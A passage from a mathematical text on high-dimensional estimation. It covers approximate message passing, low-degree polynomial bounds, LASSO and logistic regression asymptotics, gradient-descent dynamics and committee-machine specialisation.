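A much broader class of estimators computes each unknown as a polynomial of degree at most $D$ in the entries of $Y$. The coefficients may depend in any way on the model, but not on the data. The degree is a proxy for running time, since a polynomial of degree $D$ in $d^2$ entries has at most about $d^{2D}$ terms.

AMP is close to such a polynomial when polynomials replace its denoisers. If $f(x)=x^2$, for example, two steps from the all-ones vector produce the sum

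$$\sum_{j,k,l}Y_{ij}Y_{jk}Y_{jl}.$$

Drawing a line between the two indices of each factor gives a tree with root $i$, one child $j$ and two grandchildren $k$ and $l$. Montanari and Wein show that AMP corresponds to tree-shaped sums, which it evaluates level by level using about $d^2$ operations per level, instead of the $d^{D+1}$ that direct summation would take.

General polynomials also contain products whose indices form loops, but in the spiked Wigner model these contribute nothing in the limit. Roughly, if the prior has mean $\mu\ne0$, the tree-shaped sum $\sum_{j,k}Y_{ij}Y_{jk}$ has a signal part of about $\lambda^2\mu w^*_i$ and noise of order 1, so it is informative. The triangle $\sum_{j,k}Y_{ij}Y_{jk}Y_{ki}$ has a signal part of order $1/d$ and noise of order $1/\sqrt d$, so its signal is negligible relative to its noise when $d$ is large.

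Montanari and Wein use this structure to prove that, for priors with nonzero mean, no polynomial of constant degree has a smaller limiting error than AMP, and that polynomials of sufficiently high constant degree come arbitrarily close to AMP's error. Letting the degree grow with $d$ is harder because the number of loop-shaped terms grows quickly, so terms that vanish individually might not vanish when added together. *Almost Sharp Equivalence Between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, September 2026) extends the lower bound on error to degrees growing more slowly than $d^{1/60}$, for priors with nonzero mean and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An earlier technique averaged over the signal to bound what polynomials can achieve, but that bound is too loose once a polynomial can recover some information about the signal. Li instead conditions on an extra noisy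 observation of every weight, at the signal-to-noise ratio at which AMP stops improving.

Two months later, *Degree-$o(n)$ optimality of Approximate Message Passing* settled most of the question. (The $n$ in the title is the matrix size, $d$ in the notation used here.) Its results hold for priors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, including those with mean zero, and they measure the error on the matrix $w^*w^{*\top}$ because the sign of $w^*$ may be unrecoverable:

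- If AMP's fixed point is stable, no polynomial of degree $o(d)$, meaning any degree that grows more slowly than $d$, has a smaller limiting error than AMP.
- Polynomials of degree of order $\log d$ come arbitrarily close to AMP's error. Constant degree is enough if the prior has nonzero mean.
- Polynomials of degree of order $d$ come arbitrarily close to the best possible error, for bounded priors and all but countably many values of $\lambda$.

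The fixed point is stable if the state evolution map from one overlap to the next has slope below 1 there, so that AMP returns to it after a small disturbance. It is stable for almost every $\lambda$, but not at $\lambda=1$ for priors with mean zero or at values of $\lambda$ where AMP's error jumps. Even at these values, AMP is at least as good as any polynomial of degree $o(d^{1/5})$.

The lower bound relies on a short duality argument. Let $x$ be the quantity to estimate, and suppose that a random variable $u$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[u\,p(Y)]=\mathbb{E}[x\,p(Y)]$ for every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $D$. Expanding the square gives

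$$\mathbb{E}[(x-p)^2]=\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\mathbb{E}[(u-p)^2]\ge\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[u^2].$$

Any such $u$ therefore limits how well every polynomial can do, and a smaller $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ gives a stronger limit. Unlike an estimator, $u$ can depend on $w^*$ and the noise separately, which makes it easier to construct. The tree-shaped part of $u$ comes from expanding AMP's estimate. This method failed for the loops, whose coefficients had to come from a separate identity.

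### What the degree suggests about running time

Under the *low-degree heuristic*, polynomials of degree $D$ are about as powerful as algorithms that run in time $d^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so polynomial time corresponds to degrees of order $\log d$. By this heuristic, beating AMP in the spiked Wigner model requires time of about $e^{d^{1-o(1)}}$, which is nearly as long as summing over all possible weight vectors.

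The gap appears, for example, under a prior with 95% of the weights zero and the rest equally likely to be positive or negative. AMP does no better than guessing up to $\lambda=1$. Its error then falls slightly before dropping to the best possible error at $\lambda\approx1.0027$. The best possible error drops at a smaller $\lambda$. At almost every $\lambda$ between the two drops, the theorem shows that no polynomial of degree $o(d)$ does better than AMP. It does not rule out a better efficient algorithm that no low-degree polynomial can imitate, and such algorithms exist for other problems.

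### Tensor PCA

In *tensor PCA* (principal component analysis), the data have three or more indices instead of two:

$$T_{ijk}=s\,w^*_iw^*_jw^*_k+\text{Gaussian noise of variance 1}.$$

Low-degree polynomials do better than AMP here. Suppose the weights are $\pm1$ and AMP's estimate $u$ has $|u|^2=d$ and overlap $m$ with $w^*$. The sum $\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}u_ju_k$ then has signal $sd^2m^2$ and noise of about $d$, so the next overlap is about $sdm^2$, which exceeds $m$ only if $sdm>1$. A random start has $m\approx1/\sqrt d$, so AMP needs $s$ to be at least about $d^{-1/2}$.

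A better method computes the matrix with entries $M_{il}=\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}T_{ljk}$ for $i\ne l$. Its signal part is $s^2d^2w^*_iw^*_l$, with an eigenvalue of about $s^2d^3$. The noise in each entry is of order $d$, so the largest noise eigenvalue is of order $d^{3/2}$. The leading eigenvector therefore becomes informative about $w^*$ once $s$ exceeds a constant times $d^{-3/4}$. With $d=10{,}000$ this is roughly 0.001, compared with 0.01 for AMP. The eigenvector can be found with about $\log d$ multiplications by $M$, so a polynomial of degree of order $\log d$ can also compute it.

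The two factors in $M_{il}$ share both $j$ and $k$, which forms a loop. Loops are uninformative in the spiked Wigner model, but in tensor PCA they carry the earliest usable signal. Montanari and Wein remark that AMP has to be modified to capture such higher-order correlations in tensors.

### Exact data and hidden codes

Other algorithms also beat low-degree polynomials. Suppose that the inputs, weights and labels are all bits and that each label is the weighted sum of the inputs modulo 2. Polynomials cannot distinguish these labels from random ones, even when their degree is proportional to $d$, because any small set of equations looks completely random. Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time, but Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, note that Gaussian elimination fails once even a vanishing fraction of the equations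 is corrupted.

With weights of $\pm1$ and noiseless linear outputs, the $2^d$ possible values of a label are all different, so one exact label determines every weight. Lattice reduction, an algorithm for finding short vectors with integer coordinates, can find the weights in polynomial time from a single label with on the order of $d^2$ digits, whereas AMP needs a number of labels proportional to $d$. Noise of any fixed size erases the digits this method needs. The noiseless absolute-value and rectified linear outputs of the previous section also have exact real labels, so the conjecture that AMP is the best efficient algorithm is more likely to hold there if the labels contain a little noise.

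These examples suggested that low-degree polynomials might do as well as any efficient algorithm that tolerates noise. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned this into a precise conjecture about detecting hidden structure. It applies when the entries of pure noise are independent and relabelling the coordinates does not change the distribution of the structured data. If polynomials of degree slightly above $\log d$ cannot detect the structure in this setting, no polynomial-time algorithm should be able to detect it after a random fraction of the entries has been replaced by noise.

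Buhai and colleagues disproved a stronger version that also covers slower algorithms. They hid the values of a secret polynomial in a random-looking graph with $d$ vertices. Low-degree tests fail to detect this structure up to a degree close to $d$, but a decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes detects it in time $d^{O(\log d)}$, despite the noise. They also constructed rotationally invariant matrices for which the largest eigenvalue reveals a difference that low-degree polynomials do not detect. The entries of these matrices are dependent even without hidden structure, so low-degree evidence is weaker for the kind of matrices that VAMP handles.

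Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* disproved the original version of the conjecture in July 2026. In the construction, each vertex of a graph has a hidden string of about $\log d$ bits, and its links to a small set of reference vertices are low-degree polynomials, modulo 2, in that string. Any small set of links looks like independent coin flips. The test writes each vertex's links as a column of bits and extends the column with products of its entries. Products of low-degree polynomials still have fairly low degree, so the extended columns all lie in a small space and become linearly dependent once there are enough of them. In a random graph, they are almost always linearly independent. If the noise rate is low enough, enough columns are unaffected by noise for the test to work, and it takes time proportional to $d^2$.

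Mao concludes that a correct general conjecture needs an additional condition. Nobody has yet identified such a condition, so the low-degree results remain evidence about particular models. *Degree-$o(n)$ optimality of Approximate Message Passing* acknowledges the counterexamples but counts the spiked Wigner model among the core problems for which the heuristic is most likely to hold.

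## Overlaps of estimators found by training

Most people fit a model to data by choosing a loss function, often adding a penalty on large weights, and running an optimiser until the loss stops falling. State evolution can predict the overlap of the resulting estimate even though AMP was never run. To do this, one designs an AMP iteration whose fixed points satisfy the optimality conditions of the loss, proves that the iteration converges to the minimiser, and uses state evolution to compute the minimiser's overlap. The prediction holds for any optimiser that finds the minimum, because AMP is used only in the proof.

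### The LASSO

The LASSO estimate minimises $\frac12|y-Xw|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$. As calculated earlier, a fixed point of AMP with soft threshold $\theta$ minimises this cost with penalty $\lambda=\alpha\theta(1-b)$, where $b$ is the number of nonzero weights divided by the number of labels. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices*, complete the argument by showing that AMP converges to the minimiser.

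They set the threshold at each step to a fixed multiple $c$ of the noise level, $\theta_t=c\,\tau_t$. The fixed point of state evolution is then

$$\tau^2=\frac1\alpha\Big(\Delta+\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta(W+\tau Z;\,c\tau)-W)^2\big]\Big).$$

If $c$ is above a minimum value, this equation has exactly one solution and the recursion converges to it from any start. When the noise is much larger than the weights, soft thresholding leaves an error of $2\tau^2[(1+c^2)\Phi(-c)-c\,\phi(c)]$. Below the minimum $c$, this error exceeds $\alpha\tau^2$, so the noise grows from step to step. For $\alpha=0.64$, the minimum $c$ is about 0.27.

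The user of the LASSO chooses $\lambda$, not $c$, so the prediction needs a conversion between them. Replacing $b$ with its predicted value gives

$$\lambda=\alpha\,c\,\tau\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Pr\big(|W+\tau Z|>c\tau\big)\Big).$$

Bayati and Montanari show that every positive penalty corresponds to exactly one $c$. Solving the two equations together at a given penalty gives $\tau$, and the LASSO's predicted error is $E=\alpha\tau^2-\Delta$.

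Their simulations used $\alpha=0.64$ and weights that are $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 0.064 each and otherwise zero. The label noise was $\Delta=0.128$ in the scaling used here. Solving the equations for three values of $c$ gives the following:

| $c$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Nonzero weights | Overlap $m$ | Self-overlap $q$ | Squared error | $m/\sqrt{q\rho}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 37% | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.52 |
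| 1.5 | 0.40 | 19% | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.096 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 9% | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.106 | 0.42 |

The estimate $w=0$ has error 0.128, so the best of these penalties reduces the error by a quarter. The smallest penalty gives the best direction but not the lowest squared error, because it leaves the norm of the estimate too large.

### Why AMP converges to the minimiser

State evolution tracks the covariance between steps, and it shows that successive AMP iterates approach each other. After many steps, the estimate therefore nearly satisfies the optimality condition of the LASSO. That alone does not guarantee that the estimate is near the minimiser. When there are fewer labels than weights, $X$ maps many directions to zero, and a distant point could have almost the same objective value.

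Bayati and Montanari rule this out as follows. Let $e$ be the difference between the LASSO solution and a late AMP estimate. Moving from the AMP estimate to the LASSO solution does not increase the LASSO objective, which forces $Xe$ to be small. It also forces $e$ to be small outside the set $S$ of coordinates whose readings pass the threshold or fall just short of it, because moving any other weight away from zero increases the penalty more than it can improve the fit. So $e$ must be small everywhere unless the columns of $X$ in $S$ are nearly linearly dependent.

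Columns can be linearly independent only if there are fewer of them than labels. By state evolution, the size of $S$ divided by $n$ is close to $b$, and $b<1$ exactly when $\lambda$ is positive. Standard results for a fixed set of columns do not apply because $S$ depends on $X$. Bayati and Montanari reuse the conditioning argument to show that enough of the matrix is still random after the iteration has determined $S$.

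The theorem takes $d$ to infinity first, then the number of AMP steps. For any tolerance, some number of steps independent of $d$ brings the estimate within that tolerance of the LASSO solution. The LASSO solution does not depend on the number of steps, so its error has an exact limit.

Bayati and Montanari tested the formula by solving the LASSO with standard convex optimisers for 200 to 2,000 weights. They used Gaussian matrices, random-sign matrices, gene expression measurements and sparse yes-or-no features from hospital records. The prediction was accurate from a few hundred weights on, and the four kinds of matrix gave nearly identical results. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) extends the proof to Gaussian matrices with dependent entries, again by showing that AMP converges to the LASSO solution.

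### General losses

Suppose the learner minimises

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^n\ell(x_\mu\cdot w,\,y_\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^d h(w_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and $h$ a penalty. GAMP handles this case if its two functions solve small minimisation problems instead of computing posterior means. The *proximal operator* of the loss is

$$\mathrm{prox}(\omega)=\arg\min_z\Big\{\ell(z,y)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V}\Big\},$$

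a compromise between fitting the label and staying close to the prediction $\omega$. The functions are

$$g_{\rm out}(\omega,y,V)=\frac{\mathrm{prox}(\omega)-\omega}{V},\qquad \eta(R;r)=\arg\min_w\Big\{h(w)+\frac r2(w-R)^2\Big\}.$$

A fixed point of this algorithm satisfies the optimality conditions. Setting the derivative in the proximal operator to zero gives $g_{\rm out}=-\ell'(z,y)$ at $z=\mathrm{prox}(\omega)$, with $\ell'$ the derivative in $z$. The Onsager line $\omega=Xw-Vg$ gives $z=\omega+Vg=Xw$, so $g=-\ell'(Xw,y)$. The denoiser gives $h'(w)=r(R-w)$, and the line for $R$ makes the right-hand side equal to $X^\top g$. Therefore

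$$X^\top\ell'(Xw,y)+h'(w)=0,$$

which says that the gradient of the total cost is zero.

Since the learner does not use the true posterior, $m$ and $q$ need separate equations, and these are the ones for a mismatched GAMP learner. With a ridge penalty $h(w)=\lambda w^2/2$ the denoiser is linear, and they become

$$m=\frac{A\rho}{\lambda+r},\qquad q=\frac{A^2\rho+B}{(\lambda+r)^2},\qquad V=\frac1{\lambda+r},$$

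with $A=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\partial_zg_{\rm out}]$ as before, and

$$B=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\ell'^2],\qquad r=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell''}{1+V\ell''}\right].$$

The loss derivatives are taken at $\mathrm{prox}(\omega)$. Here $V$ is the *response* rather than a posterior variance, and it measures how far the estimate of a weight moves under a small extra force. Solving these equations numerically gives the minimiser's overlap and self-overlap, and hence its error on new inputs.

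### The stability condition

The argument works only if AMP converges, and it is not enough for $m$ and $q$ to settle. The estimates themselves must stop moving. Consider two runs whose estimates differ slightly in a direction unrelated to $X$. One step multiplies the squared distance between them by

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_\omega g_{\rm out})^2\big]\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta'^2]}{r^2},$$

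which must be below 1. The Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model marks where the corresponding factor reaches 1.

Convex losses with convex penalties satisfy the condition. Let $u=V\ell''/(1+V\ell'')$, which lies between 0 and 1 when the loss is convex. Then $\partial_\omega g_{\rm out}=-u/V$ and $r=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[u]/V$. The slope $\eta'$ also lies between 0 and 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\eta'^2]\le\mathbb{E}[\eta']=rV$. The factor is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[u^2]/\mathbb{E}[u]$, which is below 1. For the LASSO, $u$ is the constant $b$, so the factor is $b$.

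Non-convex losses can break each step of this calculation. For labels $y=z^2$ and the loss $\frac14(z^2-y)^2$, the second derivative is $3z^2-y$, which is negative when $z^2<y/3$. In that region $u$ is negative, and its magnitude grows without bound as $\ell''$ approaches $-1/V$, so the factor can exceed 1. The minimum that defines the proximal operator can also jump as $\omega$ changes, which violates the smoothness that state evolution assumes. If the factor exceeds 1, AMP does not converge, so the optimality condition cannot be applied. Even when AMP converges, a point with zero gradient need not be the global minimum, and an optimiser started elsewhere may stop at a different point.

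### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models a yes-or-no outcome by $\Pr(y=1)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and fits the weights by maximum likelihood, usually without a penalty. Textbook theory, which holds $d$ fixed as $n$ grows, predicts nearly unbiased coefficients and gives formulas for their standard errors. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows that both the prediction and the formulas fail in the proportional limit.

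The estimate does not always exist. If a plane through the origin separates the positive labels from the negative ones, lengthening $w$ always improves the fit and the likelihood has no maximum. For Gaussian inputs, the estimate exists in the limit if

$$\frac1\alpha<\min_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-tU,0)^2\big],$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $U$ has density $2\phi(u)/(1+e^{-\sqrt\rho u})$. If the labels are pure noise ($\rho=0$), this requires $\alpha>2$. Stronger signals require more samples, because they make the classes easier to separate.

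When the estimate exists, Sur and Candès describe it by three equations, which are the ones above with $\lambda=0$. The denoiser is then $\eta(R)=R$, so each fitted coefficient behaves like the true one multiplied by a constant $m/\rho > 1$, plus Gaussian noise. At $\alpha=5$ and $\rho=5$ the constant is 1.499, so the fit exaggerates effects by about half on average. The standard deviation of the coefficients is about 1.8 times the textbook value.

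Sur and Candès checked the predictions at $\alpha=10$ and $\rho=5$, with half of the coefficients equal to zero. For each size they averaged 68,000 fits. The noise column uses their scaling, where the inputs have variance $1/n$:

| | Inflation factor | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.1678 | 3.3466 |
| Simulated, $d=200$ | 1.1703 | 3.3567 |
| Simulated, $d=400$ | 1.1687 | 3.3519 |
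| Simulated, $d=800$ | 1.1681 | 3.3489 |

The deviations are at most 0.3% and shrink as the dimension grows. Ten samples per coefficient, a common rule of thumb for when the textbook formulas are safe to use, still leaves a bias of 17% here.

Inflation distorts the predicted probabilities without changing which class the model predicts. At $\alpha=5$, the numbers above imply $m=7.5$ and $q=15.7$, so when the predicted log-odds are 3, the true log-odds average $3m/q\approx1.4$. The model then assigns a probability of 95% to an outcome that occurs about three quarters of the time. Significance tests are also affected. With 4,000 samples and 800 variables, the standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level wrongly found an irrelevant variable significant in 10.8% of simulations. The theory corrects the test by rescaling its reference distribution, and the corrected rate was 5.0% in simulations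 at $\alpha=10$.

These corrections depend on the unknown coefficients only through $\rho$. Sur and Candès estimate $\rho$ from the ratio of variables to samples at which the two classes become separable. Their simulations with genotype-like inputs, which take the values 0, 1 and 2, also matched the Gaussian theory.

### The path of gradient descent

Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and with a non-convex loss the endpoint depends on the route. So the overlap at every step matters too. Gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ and no penalty is

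$$w^{t+1}=w^t-\gamma X^\top\ell'(Xw^t,y).$$

This is a first-order method, so it is equivalent to an AMP iteration with memory followed by arithmetic on the iterates. The conversion is easy to see for the weighted sums $z^t=Xw^t$ on the training inputs. After one step, each label's own gradient returns in its prediction as $-\gamma\ell'(z^0_\mu,y_\mu)$, the kind of term that the Onsager correction cancels. Gradient descent leaves it in, so $z^1_\mu=\omega^1_\mu-\gamma\ell'(z^0_\mu,y_\mu)$, where $\omega^1_\mu$ is the Gaussian quantity that state evolution describes. At later steps every earlier gradient contributes:

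$$z^t_\mu=\omega^t_\mu-\gamma\sum_{s<t}\mathcal{K}_{ts}\,\ell'(z^s_\mu,y_\mu).$$

The response $\mathcal{K}_{ts}$ measures how much a push on a weight at step $s$ still affects that weight at step $t$. The variables $\omega^0_\mu,\omega^1_\mu,\dots$ are jointly Gaussian, with covariances $w^t\cdot w^s/d$. A typical weight follows a similar equation, in which its change at step $t$ is the sum of a multiple of the true weight, multiples of its own current and past values, and Gaussian noise correlated across steps.

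Physicists call this system *dynamical mean-field theory*. It tracks the overlap with $w^*$, the correlation between the estimates at every pair of steps, and two response functions, one for the weights and one for the loss gradients. The correlations and response functions depend on pairs of steps, whereas state evolution for Bayes-optimal AMP tracks one number per step.

*The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021) proves the equations for gradient flow, the limit of small steps, by discretising time, mapping the discretised flow to AMP and then shrinking the time step. The theorem covers matrices with independent entries whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) proves the discrete-time version by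 applying the conditioning argument directly to gradient descent. This version covers momentum, batches that contain a fixed fraction of the data, and Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates. Both theorems fix the training time as $d$ grows, so neither covers an escape from zero overlap.

A small example shows what reusing the data does. Let every label be zero, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, with the loss $\frac12(z-y)^2$ and a random start with $|w^0|^2/d=1$. The best estimate is then $w=0$. The mean squared prediction errors follow from the average powers of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$:

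| Step | Training error | Test error | Test error with new data at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The first training error follows from the formula for $z^1$. Here $\omega^1$ has variance 0.5 and covariance 0.5 with $z^0$, so $z^1=\omega^1-0.5z^0$ has variance $0.5-0.5+0.25=0.25$. No past gradients are subtracted for a new input, so its prediction has the variance of $\omega^1$, 0.5. When every step uses new data, there is no memory, and Gerbelot and colleagues show that a typical weight shrinks by a fixed factor at each step and receives independent noise. Their simulation of this case matched the theory with only 50 samples and 100 weights.

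Celentano and colleagues prove that if the dynamical equations converge exponentially fast, their limit satisfies fixed-point equations, which for convex losses are equivalent to the proximal-operator equations for the minimiser. Exponential convergence holds for a convex loss with a ridge penalty, and for a strongly convex loss when $\alpha>1$. It is not known when convergence is exponential for non-convex losses, and statistical physics predicts that some non-convex systems behave quite differently at long times.

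### Decoupled Descent

If the theory gives the exact difference between training and test predictions, an algorithm can remove it. Lovig (2026), in *Decoupled Descent*, alters full-batch gradient descent in this way, so that the training error keeps tracking the test error. For a single weight vector, the basic rule is

$$h^t=Xw^t+\gamma\sum_{s<t}\ell'(h^s,y),$$

$$w^{t+1}=w^t-\gamma\Big(X^\top\ell'(h^t,y)-\alpha\,\langle\ell''(h^t,y)\rangle\,w^t\Big),$$

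where the angle brackets average over the samples. The first line adds back the influence of each label's own past gradients, and the algorithm computes the next gradient at $h^t$ instead of at the actual training predictions $Xw^t$. The second line subtracts from the gradient its component along the current weights. After this correction, a push on a weight persists undiminished, so every response $\mathcal{K}_{ts}$ equals 1 and a plain sum is the right correction in the first line.

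This is AMP with a particular choice of functions. Its state evolution shows that the entries of $h^t$ and their labels have the same joint distribution as predictions on new inputs and their labels. The average training loss evaluated at $h^t$ therefore converges to the test loss at every fixed step. GAMP's predictions $\omega_\mu$ have the same property. A user can choose a stopping time, step size or architecture by this training error without setting aside validation data.

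Both errors can still rise under this guarantee. In the example with zero labels, one step of the basic rule raises both from 1 to 1.25, because the rule subtracts the part of the gradient that shrank the weights towards the right answer and leaves only noise. Lovig's general version includes a damping factor $\beta$, which replaces $w^t$ with $\beta w^t$ in the update and multiplies the gradient from step $s$ by $\beta^{t-1-s}$ in the sum. With $\beta=0.5$, the first step of the example produces the same weights as gradient descent, and both errors are 0.5. After the second step, both errors are 0.375. Gradient descent has the same test error at that point, but its training error is 0.125.

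Lovig's first experiment used an XOR problem with 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions. The inputs form four clusters, and the label depends on the combination of two signs. With a weak signal, gradient descent overfitted, while Decoupled Descent kept both training and test error near $\log 2$, the loss of a random guess. With a medium signal, Decoupled Descent reached a lower test error than gradient descent, and with a strong signal the two performed alike. Mild damping ($\beta=0.9$) worked better than no damping or $\beta=0.8$.

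The second experiment classified handwritten zeros and eights from 800 images with added discrete noise. Training and test errors agreed for networks with 3, 9 and 27 hidden units, although the noise was not Gaussian. The third experiment was the hardest test because it added no noise. Its inputs were features that a pretrained image network extracted from photographs of cats and dogs. Decoupled Descent narrowed the gap between the training and test errors but did not close it, even after preprocessing that made the features more nearly Gaussian.

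The proof requires each input to come from one of finitely many Gaussian clusters with the same spherical covariance, and the label may depend only on the cluster. The proof therefore does not cover labels that depend on a weighted sum of the input coordinates, as in the teacher-student model. The loss must also be smooth, and only the first layer of the network may grow with the dimension. The method needs the full data set at every step, and Lovig reports that a step can take longer by a factor of roughly the number of hidden units.

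## Networks with a few hidden units

A two-layer neural network with $p$ hidden units computes $p$ weighted sums of its input and combines them into one output. In the teacher-student version, the teacher has $p$ weight vectors $w^*_1,\dots,w^*_p$, and the label is

$$y = g(z_1,\dots,z_p),\qquad z_k = x\cdot w^*_k,$$

where the function $g$ is known and may include noise. This is a *multi-index model*, and the generalised linear model is the case $p=1$. The number of units stays fixed as $d$ grows. Unless stated otherwise, the weights are independent standard Gaussians, so $z_1,\dots,z_p$ are also independent standard Gaussians in the limit.

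### The overlap matrix

With $p$ true vectors and $p$ estimates, the overlap is a $p\times p$ matrix:

$$M_{kl} = \frac{w_k\cdot w^*_l}{d}.$$

As in regression with several labels per input, the diagonal entries of $M$ compare each estimate with its own true vector, and the off-diagonal entries compare it with another unit's true vector. For example, if both estimates in a two-unit network equal $c\,(w^*_1+w^*_2)$, all four entries of $M$ are $c$. The estimates then contain information about the sum of the two true vectors but not about how they differ.

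Many functions $g$ don't change when two units swap places, so the labels don't determine which unit is which. In *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025) therefore renumber the units after each run to make $M$ as close to diagonal as possible.

The algorithm is GAMP with vectors in place of numbers. Let $w_i$ now hold the estimates of the $i$-th weight of all $p$ units. Starting from $w^0=0$, $g^{-1}=0$ and $V^0=I$, each step is

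$$\omega^t_\mu=\sum_i X_{\mu i}w^t_i-V^tg^{t-1}_\mu,\qquad g^t_\mu=g_{\rm out}(\omega^t_\mu,y_\mu,V^t),\qquad A^t=-\frac1d\sum_\mu\partial_\omega g_{\rm out}(\omega^t_\mu,y_\mu,V^t),$$

$$w^{t+1}_i=(I+A^t)^{-1}\Big(\sum_\mu X_{\mu i}\,g^t_\mu+A^tw^t_i\Big),\qquad V^{t+1}=(I+A^t)^{-1}.$$

Here $V^t$ and $A^t$ are $p\times p$ matrices, and $g_{\rm out}=V^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[z\,|\,y,\omega,V]-\omega)$ is a vector with one correction for each unit. State evolution, which follows from the earlier theorems for several weight vectors, is

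$$M^{t+1}=G\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}\,g_{\rm out}^\top]\big),\qquad G(X)=(I+X)^{-1}X.$$

The average is over predictions $\omega$ with covariance $M^t$, weighted sums $z$ equal to $\omega$ plus Gaussian noise of covariance $I-M^t$, and the resulting labels. For $p=1$, $G$ is $r/(1+r)$. Troiani and colleagues prove that $M^{t+1}-M^t$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so AMP's error never increases in any direction.

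### The committee machine

In a *committee machine* the hidden units vote, and the output is the majority:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^p\mathrm{sign}(z_k)\Big].$$

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) derived AMP for this network in *The committee machine* and compared it with the best possible estimator. They analyzed that estimator using a matrix version of the potential $f(q,r)$. Their proof that this potential gives the correct free entropy depends on one unproved technical assumption.

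With two hidden units and the convention $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, the label is 0 when the units disagree. At the first step $\omega=0$. A label of $+1$ implies that both weighted sums are positive, so each has mean $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A label of $-1$ makes both means $-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and a label of 0 leaves them at zero. Half of the labels are $\pm1$, so every entry of $\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}g_{\rm out}^\top]$ is $1/\pi$. At $\alpha=1$ the function $G$ turns this into an overlap matrix whose four entries are all 0.194, so both estimates point in the same average direction.

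For small $\alpha$, AMP's estimates of the two hidden units do not separate. Swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$ flips the sign of $z_1-z_2$ but leaves the label unchanged, so even when AMP estimates $z_1+z_2$ accurately, the data are equally compatible with either sign of the difference. Absolute-value outputs create the same ambiguity, and AMP resolves it in the same way. When $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, a tiny overlap with the difference $w^*_1-w^*_2$ grows. The estimates then separate, and each aligns with one of the teacher's units. Physicists call this the *specialisation* transition.

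For two units with Gaussian weights, specialisation begins at $\alpha\approx2.04$, and the overlap with the difference between the two units' weights rises continuously from zero. Aubin and colleagues ran AMP with 10,000 weights per unit and 10 data sets for each setting. Every run converged from a random start, and the results agreed closely with state evolution.

Binary weights add a hard phase. The best possible estimator becomes perfect at $\alpha\approx1.54$, but AMP only specialises (starts to distinguish the hidden units) at $\alpha\approx1.58$ and jumps to perfect prediction at $\alpha\approx1.99$.

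If the hidden units are linear, the label depends only on $\sum_kz_k$, so there is nothing further to learn and no specialisation.

The gap is much larger when the network is wide. Aubin and colleagues take $d\to\infty$ first and then let $p$ grow, with Gaussian weights. The overlap matrix takes the form $q_dI+(q_a/p)\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, $q_a$ measures knowledge of the average direction and $q_d$ measures specialisation. Half the squared error of the averaged prediction is then

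$$\frac1\pi\arccos\Big[\frac2\pi\big(q_a+\arcsin q_d\big)\Big].$$

A single random sample from the posterior mislabels this same fraction of new inputs. The fraction is 0.28 when the average direction is fully known and there is no specialisation ($q_a=1$, $q_d=0$). A learner who predicts the more probable label in this state still mislabels about 21% of new inputs, because the average direction determines only the linear part of each vote.

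From $\alpha\approx7.17\,p$ a second, specialised fixed point exists, and from $\alpha\approx7.65\,p$ it is the best possible solution. Its error drops well below 0.28 and decays like $1.25\,p/\alpha$. AMP remains at 0.28 for any fixed $\alpha/p$, however large, and Aubin and colleagues conclude from the large-$p$ expansion that it needs $\alpha$ of at least order $p^2$ to do better. For a network with 100 hidden units, AMP would need on the order of 100 times more data than the information limit.

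### Three kinds of direction

Specialisation is one case of a general pattern in which AMP learns some combinations of the hidden vectors immediately and others only after a threshold. Troiani and colleagues classify these combinations, representing $\sum_kv_kw^*_k$ by the direction $v$ in the $p$-dimensional space of hidden units.

A direction $v$ is *trivial* if the average of $v\cdot z$ given the label is nonzero for some labels, or equivalently if some function of the label correlates with $v\cdot z$. The first step of AMP then gives a nonzero overlap along $v$ for any $\alpha>0$. When the label is a sum of signs, $\sum_k\mathrm{sign}(z_k)$, only the all-ones direction is trivial. When $y=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, all three directions are trivial, since a very large label makes positive values of $z_2$ and $z_3$ more likely.

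When no direction is trivial, $M=0$ is a fixed point, and the question is whether a small overlap grows. Define

$$H(y)=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top|\,y]-I,$$

which measures what the label reveals about the squares and products of the weighted sums. Near $M=0$, the state evolution recursion is approximately

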